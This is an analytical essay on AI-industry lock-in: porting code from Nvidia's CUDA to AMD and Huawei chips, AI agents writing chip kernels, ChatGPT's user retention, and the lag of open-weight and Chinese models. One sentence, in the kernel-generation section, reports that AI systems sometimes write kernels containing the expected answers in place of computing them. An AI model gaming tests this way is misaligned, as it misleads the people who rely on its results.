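A program that uses only PyTorch's standard operations can often run on AMD's chips with few changes. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) explains that PyTorch still labels the AMD chip "cuda" but sends each command to AMD's counterpart to CUDA, ROCm, which has its own replacements for cuBLAS and cuDNN.

Custom kernels are harder to move. According to *HetGPU* (2025), developers can either maintain a separate version for each make of chip or use an automatic translator such as AMD's HIPIFY. In AMD's own test on one signal-processing program, HIPIFY preserved up to 81% of the CUDA code, which would leave at least 19% for someone to deal with by hand.

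*Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) reports that programs converted from CUDA still need manual tuning, and that the largest burden comes from later ROCm updates. Each AMD driver supports only a few ROCm versions, and most of the converted molecular simulation programs have more bugs than the CUDA originals because they are newer.

Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips seems much harder. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes getting two demanding AI systems to work on a machine with 16 of these chips. This took 12 changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a program for running language models. One fault silently corrupted the model's output. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made the systems faster, and needed a separate program to check every 30 seconds whether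 the service had failed.

Both systems eventually gave correct results. Yu concluded that engineering work, not hardware, made up most of the total cost of using the chips. The study covers only one machine and two models that use the least mature parts of Huawei's software, so simpler models would probably cause less trouble.

### Lost performance and scarce skills

A program that gives the right answer on a new chip may still run too slowly to be worth moving. Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford, found that a common way of dividing work within an Nvidia chip performs badly on AMD chips. But programmers could use the same high-level code for both if they described the work as operations on small blocks of data, called tiles, and left the details to chip-specific software.

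Large companies have already closed much of the gap. In October 2026, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reported that Meta had trained recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips, with overall performance comparable to Nvidia's. AMD was still behind in matrix multiplication, partly because its library handled unusual matrix shapes less well than Nvidia's cuBLAS. Meta got these results by redesigning the models to suit the chip, which a smaller company might not be able to afford.

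A performance lead can also be brief. When the language model MiniMax-M3 came out in 2026, AMD led a public speed benchmark within days, but by its own account Nvidia caught up fast.

Staff skills are the hardest part of the lock-in to measure, but Anthropic's estimate that preparing its software for a new AMD chip used to take up to 12 months gives a rough idea. Small research groups have much less labour to spare. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) says that researchers in its field, who simulate materials atom by atom, have limited power to make chipmakers support the operations they need. It recommends that they agree on a short list of operations and negotiate together.

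AMD neglected outside developers for years. Before December 2024, the automatic tests that check each change to PyTorch did not run on the MI300X chips AMD was then selling, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. A change could therefore break PyTorch on those chips without anyone noticing. AMD set up a team to work with developers in January 2025 and progressed rapidly over the next few months.

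### Networking and reserved supply

The costs of moving code, tuning it and retraining staff are switching costs. Nvidia's networking advantage is partly one of technological leadership. Large models need many chips that constantly exchange data, and Nvidia sells racks in which 72 GPUs work almost as one. In 2025 SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI355X competitive with Nvidia's eight-GPU server for running small and medium models, but not with the 72-GPU rack. Even a new customer with no CUDA code would still have had a reason to choose Nvidia, though a rival can end this advantage by building a better rack.

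Nvidia's contracts with suppliers are the clearest case of preemption. AI chips need advanced factories and specialized fast memory, and only a few companies can provide either. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Its total supply commitments then rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

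Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. Its supply commitments are about 13 times that, or more than three years' worth at the current rate. Nvidia may use the supply much sooner because its sales are growing so fast, but a rival with perfect software could still struggle to get enough chips made.

Preemption is also risky, because Nvidia has to honour these commitments even if demand falls. They came to $540 billion, including commitments to customers, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Suppliers can also use Nvidia's orders to pay for new factories, which might later serve its rivals. Reserved supply therefore protects a lead mainly during a shortage, whereas old CUDA code makes it harder for its owner to leave Nvidia until someone rewrites it.

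### Why the largest customers leave first

Rewriting a program costs about the same whether it will run on ten chips or a million. Let H be what a customer would spend on Nvidia hardware, p the price of a rival chip relative to Nvidia's, q the work it does relative to Nvidia's, and F the cost of moving the software. Switching pays if:

H × (1 − p/q) > F

If a rival chip cost 70% as much as Nvidia's and did 90% as much work, a customer would save 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 22%, on hardware. If moving the software cost $20 million, switching would save money only for customers who would otherwise spend more than $90 million on Nvidia chips. A laboratory with a $2 million budget would save less than $500,000 on hardware. If the rival chip did only 70% as much work, customers would save nothing on hardware at any budget.

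The largest customers seem to be reducing their dependence on Nvidia. Google has used its own chips, called TPUs, since 2015 and has its own software for them. Meta uses its own chips alongside Nvidia's and AMD's. Amazon has made it easier to run PyTorch programs on its Trainium chips, but companies still have to replace any kernels written specifically for CUDA, according to Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA's Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026).

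Nvidia's sales fit this pattern. Its revenue from the largest cloud and internet companies was $60.1 billion in the quarter to October, and the figures in its filing imply growth of about 70% over the year. Revenue from other data-centre customers grew 195%, to $47.5 billion, but that could simply mean that smaller customers started buying later.

A customer can return to a supplier after a bad experience. Microsoft tried AMD's MI300X in 2023 but skipped the next two models because of the chip's unreliable memory and poor software. SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft has since announced it will use AMD's newer MI455X.

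### AI systems that write chip code

In the example above, cutting the cost of moving software from $20 million to $1 million would lower the break-even point from $90 million of hardware to $4.5 million. AI systems may be starting to cut costs by this much.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) found that translation in a single step still worked badly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 converted PyTorch operations into AMD's language, 75.5% of the kernels compiled, but only 24.0% gave correct results. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on AMD code reached 34.0%.

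Agents that can run their code and fix the errors do far better than models given one attempt. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on writing 110 PyTorch operations for each of six kinds of chip, with up to 30 minutes per operation. All the kernels were in Triton, a language whose compilers can produce code for several makes of chip. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test. On Nvidia's chips, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 39% right in one attempt and 92% as an agent in Claude Code.

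| Chip maker | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed of its correct kernels (existing version = 1) | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Anonymous platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Anonymous platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

The stronger agent was about as accurate on most of the other chips as on Nvidia's, while AutoKernel, an agent that specialises in kernels, was much worse on all of them. But on platform A, the stronger agent's kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones. When the agent wrote replacements for routines in Nvidia's cuBLAS library, 94% were correct, but they ran at about half the speed of the originals.

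Claude Code used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) on the other chips as on Nvidia's. Zang and colleagues call this a portability tax, but the extra cost is small. They spent about $20,000 on 15 billion tokens. At that average price, all 110 operations would cost about $230 on the most expensive platform and $110 on Nvidia's. Opus probably costs more than the average, but even ten times these amounts would be small compared with an engineer's salary.

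Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model prepared AMD's MI355X chip for Anthropic's systems in about three days instead of up to 12 months, and wrote almost all the kernels (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The three-day figure covers only one stage of running one model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that it comes from a slide Anthropic showed to investors before its stock market listing. Anthropic therefore had reason to choose a flattering example, but it is also acting on the result by planning to install AMD chips that will draw two gigawatts of power.

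Reported speed gains in this field can be misleading. *LLM4LLM* (2026) sped up kernels by an average factor of 22 on one set of tasks, but a few very large gains account for most of that. The geometric mean, which extreme results distort less, was 2.7. AI systems also sometimes write kernels that contain the expected answers instead of computing them.

These AI tools make it easier for customers to leave Nvidia, but they won't necessarily make rival chips faster than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's engineers can use them too. Being able to move in days would also help customers who stay, because they could credibly threaten to leave when negotiating prices.

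None of this is visible in Nvidia's profits yet. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year. It expects 71% to 72% next quarter, but Shilov links its new pricing plans to rising costs rather than competition. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia and its rivals can all sell as many as they can make. How much CUDA still matters will be clearer when supply catches up with demand.

### Whether to export the standard

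The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has argued that this is self-defeating because Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will write software for Huawei's, and each program will make Huawei's chips more useful to the next customer, in China and elsewhere. In his view, selling chips to China would keep those developers on CUDA and help pay for Nvidia's research. In July 2025, partly for similar reasons, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

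Supporters of the restrictions, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, reply that Chinese developers lack advanced chips more than anything else. A rival can use the chips it buys to train models immediately, while any benefit from lock-in would come later, if at all. China also has its own reasons to build a chip industry, so it would probably keep investing in Huawei even if Nvidia's chips were freely available.

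The evidence on porting favours restrictions on one important point. The case for selling chips depends on developers finding it hard to leave CUDA later, and AI is making it easier to leave. The computing power developers would gain in the meantime is still worth as much as before. Yu's experience partly supports Huang, because it shows that Huawei's software was still immature in 2026 and that its users are now fixing it. Each fix they share makes the next move to Huawei easier.

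The standard could also spread without the chips. The Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads designed its programming system to mirror CUDA's commands, so a thin layer of code can replace Nvidia's functions with Moore Threads' own. China could therefore stay close to an American standard while buying nothing from Nvidia, whose latest forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China. In that case the United States would get no income from China's use of the standard and would have little control over it.

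China has begun to consider the same trade-off for its own technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese models could therefore keep spreading as a standard while the government restricted exports of technology it considered sensitive.

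### The Model Context Protocol

An AI company can also create a standard and deliberately give up control of it. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to other software, such as calendars, databases and company files. Without a common standard, connecting five AI applications to 100 tools could take 500 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 105 implementations.

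OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open software projects.

MCP has a strong network effect, because each new tool makes every compatible AI application more useful. But Anthropic can't keep that benefit to itself, just as Remington couldn't with QWERTY. MCP probably had to be open to succeed, since Anthropic's larger competitors had little reason to adopt a standard that it controlled. Anthropic gained early influence over the design and a large supply of tools that work with Claude. However, companies can also use the connectors they built for Claude with a competitor's model, so MCP may have made it easier for Anthropic's customers to switch.

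## ChatGPT: how the first mass-market chatbot has held its users

MCP makes it easier for companies to change AI models. Most individuals could already change chatbots easily, because the main ones have free versions and need no training. Even so, ChatGPT has been the most popular AI assistant almost since OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

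### Was OpenAI the pioneer?

Chatbots and products built on large language models both existed before ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s, and the companion app Replika had been available for about five years when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had let developers build on its GPT-3 model since 2020, and companies such as Jasper were already selling writing tools based on it.

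ChatGPT was arguably the first widely available assistant that could help with almost any written task. That would make OpenAI a pioneer, but only of a narrow category, and Golder and Tellis warned that almost any successful company can be called a pioneer if its category is defined narrowly enough. OpenAI fits the definition of an early leader much more clearly, since it had the largest share during the market's early growth.

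ChatGPT's head start over its main rivals was short. According to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, Perplexity followed in December 2022, and Claude and Google's Bard, now Gemini, in March 2023. OpenAI therefore had about four months before Google and Anthropic responded, compared with the 18 months Sony had before VHS appeared. ChatGPT's four years in the lead are not unusual so far, since the postwar pioneers in Golder and Tellis's study led for a median of five years.

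### A smaller share of a larger market

Momentic, a marketing agency, tracks visits to the websites of seven assistants using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb:

| Share of website visits | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
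| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

ChatGPT's share of visits to the seven sites fell by more than 16 percentage points between October 2025 and October 2026, but its visits fell by only 2%, from 6.17 billion to 6.05 billion a month. Visits to all seven sites rose from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion, and the combined gains of Gemini and Claude were larger than this increase. This fits Suarez and Lanzolla's argument about fast-growing markets, where followers can become large without taking the leader's existing customers. Some of the new visits probably came from people who kept using ChatGPT and added another assistant.

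ChatGPT's share fell to a low of 53.7% in May 2026 and then recovered slightly, while Gemini's has fallen every month since June.

### Why one estimate is 46% and another is 81%

The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's market share at 46.4% in mid-2026, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, according to Europa Press' *Claude de Anthropic y Gemini de Google logran que ChatGPT baje* (2026). But the marketing company Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six services that September, and that no other service reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

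*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) explains that Sensor Tower counts the unique users of each assistant across apps and the web. ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. ChatGPT's 46.4% share implies a total of about 2.4 billion, so the total seems to include people once for every assistant they use. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and opens Gemini once a month adds one user to each.

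Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou asked the same people about eight assistants, so the survey shows how much the results depend on the measure used. The middle row below applies what appears to be Sensor Tower's method of calculating shares to Zou's figures.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
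|---|---|---|---|
| People who used it in the past month | 86% | 77% | 34% |
| Share of users, counting each person once per assistant | 29% | 26% | 12% |
| People who use it for most of their tasks | 58% | 25% | 7% |

The average respondent had used 2.9 of the eight assistants in the past month. That is why ChatGPT's share in the middle row is only 29%, even though 86% of respondents use it and 58% rely mainly on it.

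People also use ChatGPT more intensively than its rivals. Huang gives averages of 215 minutes a month per user for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these averages by user numbers gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time spent on the three services, compared with its 55% share of their users. Epoch AI found a smaller difference in November 2025, when ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in its app and Gemini's users about 11.

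The rest of the gap comes mostly from how Graphite counts app use. Graphite's and Momentic's figures both rely on Similarweb, so website and app use can be separated. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in September, of which only about 5.9 billion were website visits. Its share of the six services was about 58% on websites and about 84% on apps.

A website visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, while an app session ends when the person stops using the app. Someone who checks a service five times in half an hour might therefore count as five app sessions but would count as one website visit. This difference favours services that people use mainly on their phones. Graphite also compared Similarweb's website estimates with several companies' own records, but had no such records for apps.

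The figures also depend on which services are counted. Graphite leaves out Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Chinese assistants such as Doubao. Similarweb's data excludes AI inside other apps, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, so it misses much of what Google and Microsoft offer.

Sessions are probably a better sign of lock-in than user counts, because they show which assistant people return to when they have a choice. A user count gives the same weight to someone who has tried Gemini once and someone who depends on it. But frequent use doesn't show that leaving would be hard, since people may return to ChatGPT simply because they like it.

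### An unplanned test of how easily people leave

OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War in early 2026, after Anthropic declined a partnership with the Pentagon. Many users objected. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. In the week of 9 to 15 March, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate, according to Huang, and many of them appeared to switch to Claude.

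Visits to Claude's website rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and reached about a billion by September, so most of the newcomers either stayed or were soon replaced. ChatGPT's monthly visits remained between 5.35 and 6.17 billion throughout.

The episode suggests that users can leave quickly when they want to, and that most didn't want to. It doesn't show how many stayed because they preferred ChatGPT and how many because leaving seemed like too much trouble. An experiment like the one Allcott and colleagues ran with Google users would help separate these explanations.

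### Habit and brand

ChatGPT seems to be more of a daily habit for its users than rival chatbots are for theirs. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* compares the share of each app's monthly users who open it on a given day. ChatGPT had the highest share, and Claude was slightly ahead of Gemini despite having far fewer users.

People also appear to use ChatGPT more the longer they have been using it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The first result is fairly good evidence of a growing habit, though better models may account for some of the increase. The second is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that can't fall.

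Starting with ChatGPT may make people like it more. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come from a competitor. But people who tried something else first may already have had different needs or tastes. The study also recruited mainly through technology forums, and these comparisons used only 237 of its 388 respondents.

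Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs were negligible. More than 80% of their respondents used at least two assistants, and satisfaction with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek was about the same. Zou's more representative survey suggests a more settled market. Four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% chose different main assistants for different kinds of task.

Brand seems to protect ChatGPT and Gemini from less familiar rivals. Zou asked people which three assistants they trusted most. Among people who had heard of Gemini but didn't use it, 60% included it, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude in the equivalent groups. Among people who used Claude, 76% included it.

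Claude may therefore be an experience good, as Bing was for many Google users. However, Claude's users chose it themselves, and many may have trusted it before they tried it, so the effect of trying it is probably smaller than the 35-point gap.

### Memory and moving it elsewhere

An assistant with memory saves facts about a user and parts of earlier conversations, then adds the relevant ones to new requests. It might save that someone is vegetarian, writes in British English and is preparing for a particular exam. A new assistant has none of this information. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that an assistant will become harder to leave as people build up years of history with it, and that the difficulty can become emotional as well as practical.

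This argument is plausible but theoretical, and there is little direct evidence yet of how many people stay because of memory. Claude's users grew by 452% in the year to May 2026, so memory didn't stop people from trying it. Memory could matter more for a person's main assistant, which handles most of their conversations and so collects the most information about them. A small initial preference might then grow stronger.

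Memory is also easier to move than a typist's skill or a company's CUDA code, because much of it is ordinary text. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Anthropic has offered a way to import memories from other assistants since 2025. Even without such a tool, users can ask ChatGPT to write down the information it has about them and paste the answer into a competitor. Years of files, projects and unfinished conversations are harder to move than a page of preferences, and a new assistant may not use them in the same way.

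*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts that rights to transfer data, along with common formats, would weaken this kind of lock-in. Such rights would let users take their own history with them, a direct benefit that data sharing between search engines doesn't offer. The effect might still be modest if most people stay because of habit or preference.

Many people avoid the problem by using several assistants at once. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) developed ideas for an essay with ChatGPT, then pasted the text into Claude to improve the style. Another had Gemini look for evidence to support ChatGPT's answers, then gave that evidence to ChatGPT to check. These users can move between assistants in a few seconds.

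### Phones and office software

Google can put Gemini in front of billions of people through Android, Search and Gmail. It reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July 2026. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that Gemini's share of the chatbot app market had risen from 14.7% to 25.2% in about a year (Fortune, 2026).

Visits to the Gemini website began to rise sharply around September 2025, when Google was building Gemini more deeply into Search. Google also released better models around that time, so these figures can't show how much of the growth came from distribution.

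Comparing Zou's figures for past-month use and main use gives a better idea of what distribution can do. The table shows the share of each assistant's users who made it their main one:

| Assistant | Used it in the past month | Share of those users who made it their main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 33% |
| Claude | 34% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35% | 12% |
| Meta AI | 21% | 3% |

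Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows and its office software, and Meta includes its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Many people have tried these assistants, but few rely on them. Employers and schools provide 72% of Copilot's paid plans, so many of its users didn't choose it themselves. Building an assistant into popular products seems very effective at getting people to try it, but much less effective at making it their favourite.

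Gemini is the exception, since a quarter of users rely mainly on it. That may be because it is a stronger product, or because people already go to Google when they have a question. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, found that people who use Copilot also tend to visit other Microsoft sites. Google's sites have far more visitors who might use its chatbot.

Chatbot usage figures may also understate Google's advantage. The Next Web reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, and that AI-written summaries appear on nearly four in ten US searches. People who get an answer from a summary have no need to open ChatGPT, and chatbot usage figures don't count those lost visits. Google can also add Gemini to its own products, so it doesn't need the kind of exclusive contract that the court banned.

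Gemini's share of website visits peaked at 28.6% in June 2026 and fell to 24.7% by October. OpenAI has kept its lead without owning a phone operating system, a major search engine or an office suite. Google's default agreements in search protected a company that most people already preferred, but its distribution advantage in assistants has to overcome most people's preference for ChatGPT.

### Businesses buy differently

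Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its November 2026 securities filing. Sunil (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* that about 13% of Claude's users pay for it. If 13% of 245 million users each paid $20 a month, they would bring in about $1.9 billion a quarter. Some subscribers pay much more, but most of the revenue must come from companies and software developers.

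OpenAI had lost its lead among businesses well before this. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in enterprise market share. Menlo had invested in Anthropic, so it was not neutral, but the later revenue figures make the finding more believable.

Anthropic did especially well in programming. In Zou's survey, 33% of people who used AI for coding relied mainly on Claude for it, close to ChatGPT's 39% and far above Claude's 7% share overall. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they can quickly notice when one model is better. A familiar brand may count for more when someone asks for advice about a difficult conversation, because they have no such test.

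Most organisations in the Menlo survey were also using several models at once. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found the same among apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. New models gained users quickly, and their use levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly took demand from competing models, while others brought in new demand.

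A company that already uses two suppliers can move work between them with little effort, so OpenAI's early lead gave it less protection among businesses than among consumers. The same is true of Anthropic's current lead, since customers who moved to Claude could move again if a competitor releases a clearly better coding model.

### Developers who stay with the first model that works

Some business customers do seem to stay. A company may write hundreds of instructions to suit one model, test them on its own documents and train staff to spot that model's typical mistakes. A new model might be better on average but fail in unfamiliar ways, and the company would have to repeat much of the testing to find those failures.

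Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, looked for this kind of loyalty in records of more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They grouped people by the month they started using a model and found that, in most groups, the number still using it fell quickly in later months.

A few early groups lasted much longer. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, as were about 40% of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro that June. Later groups for the same models left sooner. Some models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, never had a loyal group.

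Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella's shoe. In their account, developers try each new model on tasks that no existing model can do. When one finally works, they build their systems around it and have little reason to switch, even if later models are just as good.

If so, the advantage goes to the first company to do a valuable task well enough, not the first to offer a chatbot. Each jump in capability would then give a different company a chance to win loyal customers.

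The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the researchers could not see what people asked the models to do. When people kept using a model, the researchers inferred that it suited their task. The first people to try a new model may simply be more committed than those who come later. The researchers also picked out the most loyal groups after looking at the data, and some of the study's authors work for OpenRouter or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

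OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in having chosen a service that makes switching easy. They are probably less tied to one model than most businesses, so 40% may understate loyalty elsewhere. A customer who stops using a model on OpenRouter may also have started buying it directly from its developer, or have moved to that developer's next model. But the study could overstate loyalty by counting people as active if they return at all, even if they now do most of their work with a competitor.

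Even the loyal groups lost 60% of their members in five months. At a constant rate, half of the remaining members would leave about every four months, and only 11% of the original members would be left after a year. The rate may well slow, since the people most likely to leave tend to go first. But a developer would still need to keep releasing models that solve new problems, much as Samsung had to keep reinvesting in memory chips.

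## Open-weight and Chinese models: how quickly followers catch up

Companies that build around the first model to do a difficult job have less reason to stay with it once other models can do the job too. How soon that happens depends on how far the followers lag behind the frontier. Researchers most often measure the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and of Chinese models. These groups overlap a lot because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The best American models are closed, so people can use them only through a service the developer controls.

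Many of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests). Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is, then gives each model the single score that best predicts its results. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

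### The measured lags

| Date of estimate | Followers | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models | Epoch's index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| End of 2025 | Chinese models | Epoch's index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models | Epoch's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models | UK government tests of hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
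| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open-weight models | Epoch's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's first estimate of the lag for open-weight models had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later figure of four months is not good evidence that the lag grew. A Mozilla report in September 2026 also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

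Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to 2025 came from the United States. The longest Chinese lag was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model matched it in May 2024. The lag for open-weight models was shorter partly because some of the best ones were American, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was briefly level with the best closed model in mid-2024. Epoch also defined catching up more leniently for open-weight models than for Chinese ones.

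The July estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

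Closed models then improved sharply at hacking in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match that jump. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the October estimate of 6 to 7 months, which suggests that open-weight models had not matched the jump quickly.

### From scores to months

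In early 2026, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. GPT-5.5 also scored 8 points higher than GPT-5, and OpenAI released it more than eight months later. At that pace, an 8-point gap should correspond to a lag of about eight months, twice the reported figure.

Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a follower has caught up. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open-weight model needs to score higher in only 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score without this allowance, the average lag rose to six months.

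Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6. The first model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025, so the stricter rule gives a lag of five months. If the lenient rule treats K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), the lag is only two and a half months, counted from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9).

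The gap in points and the lag in months also diverge because the frontier moves in jumps. K2.6 trailed the frontier by about 6 points on the day it came out. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to nearly 8 points, but under the stricter rule the lag had grown by only three days.

These lags all look backward, to when the leader was as good as the follower is now. A leader may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If both sides progress steadily:

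backward-looking lag = gap in points / leader's points per year

forward-looking lag = gap in points / follower's points per year

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates that Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, if Moonshot were 8 points behind, Anthropic would have passed Moonshot's current level 3.8 months ago, and Moonshot would need 7 months to reach Anthropic's current level. From past trends, scaling01 projected that the fastest Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its announcement, with a plausible range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

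### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a 6-to-8-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

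K3 reached the frontier in some areas. It ranked first for front-end code, which controls what users see on a website, in a ranking based on people's preferences. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (The Decoder) reports that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics benchmark, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

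The choice of index matters just as much. scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives most of its weight to coding and agent tasks. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that the Epoch score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. So although K3 was impressive, it is weak evidence that Chinese developers had begun to catch up faster.

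Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily. Percentage gaps can shrink on a test with a maximum score as everyone approaches the maximum, even if the follower is still just as many months behind.

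### Public tests and unreleased models

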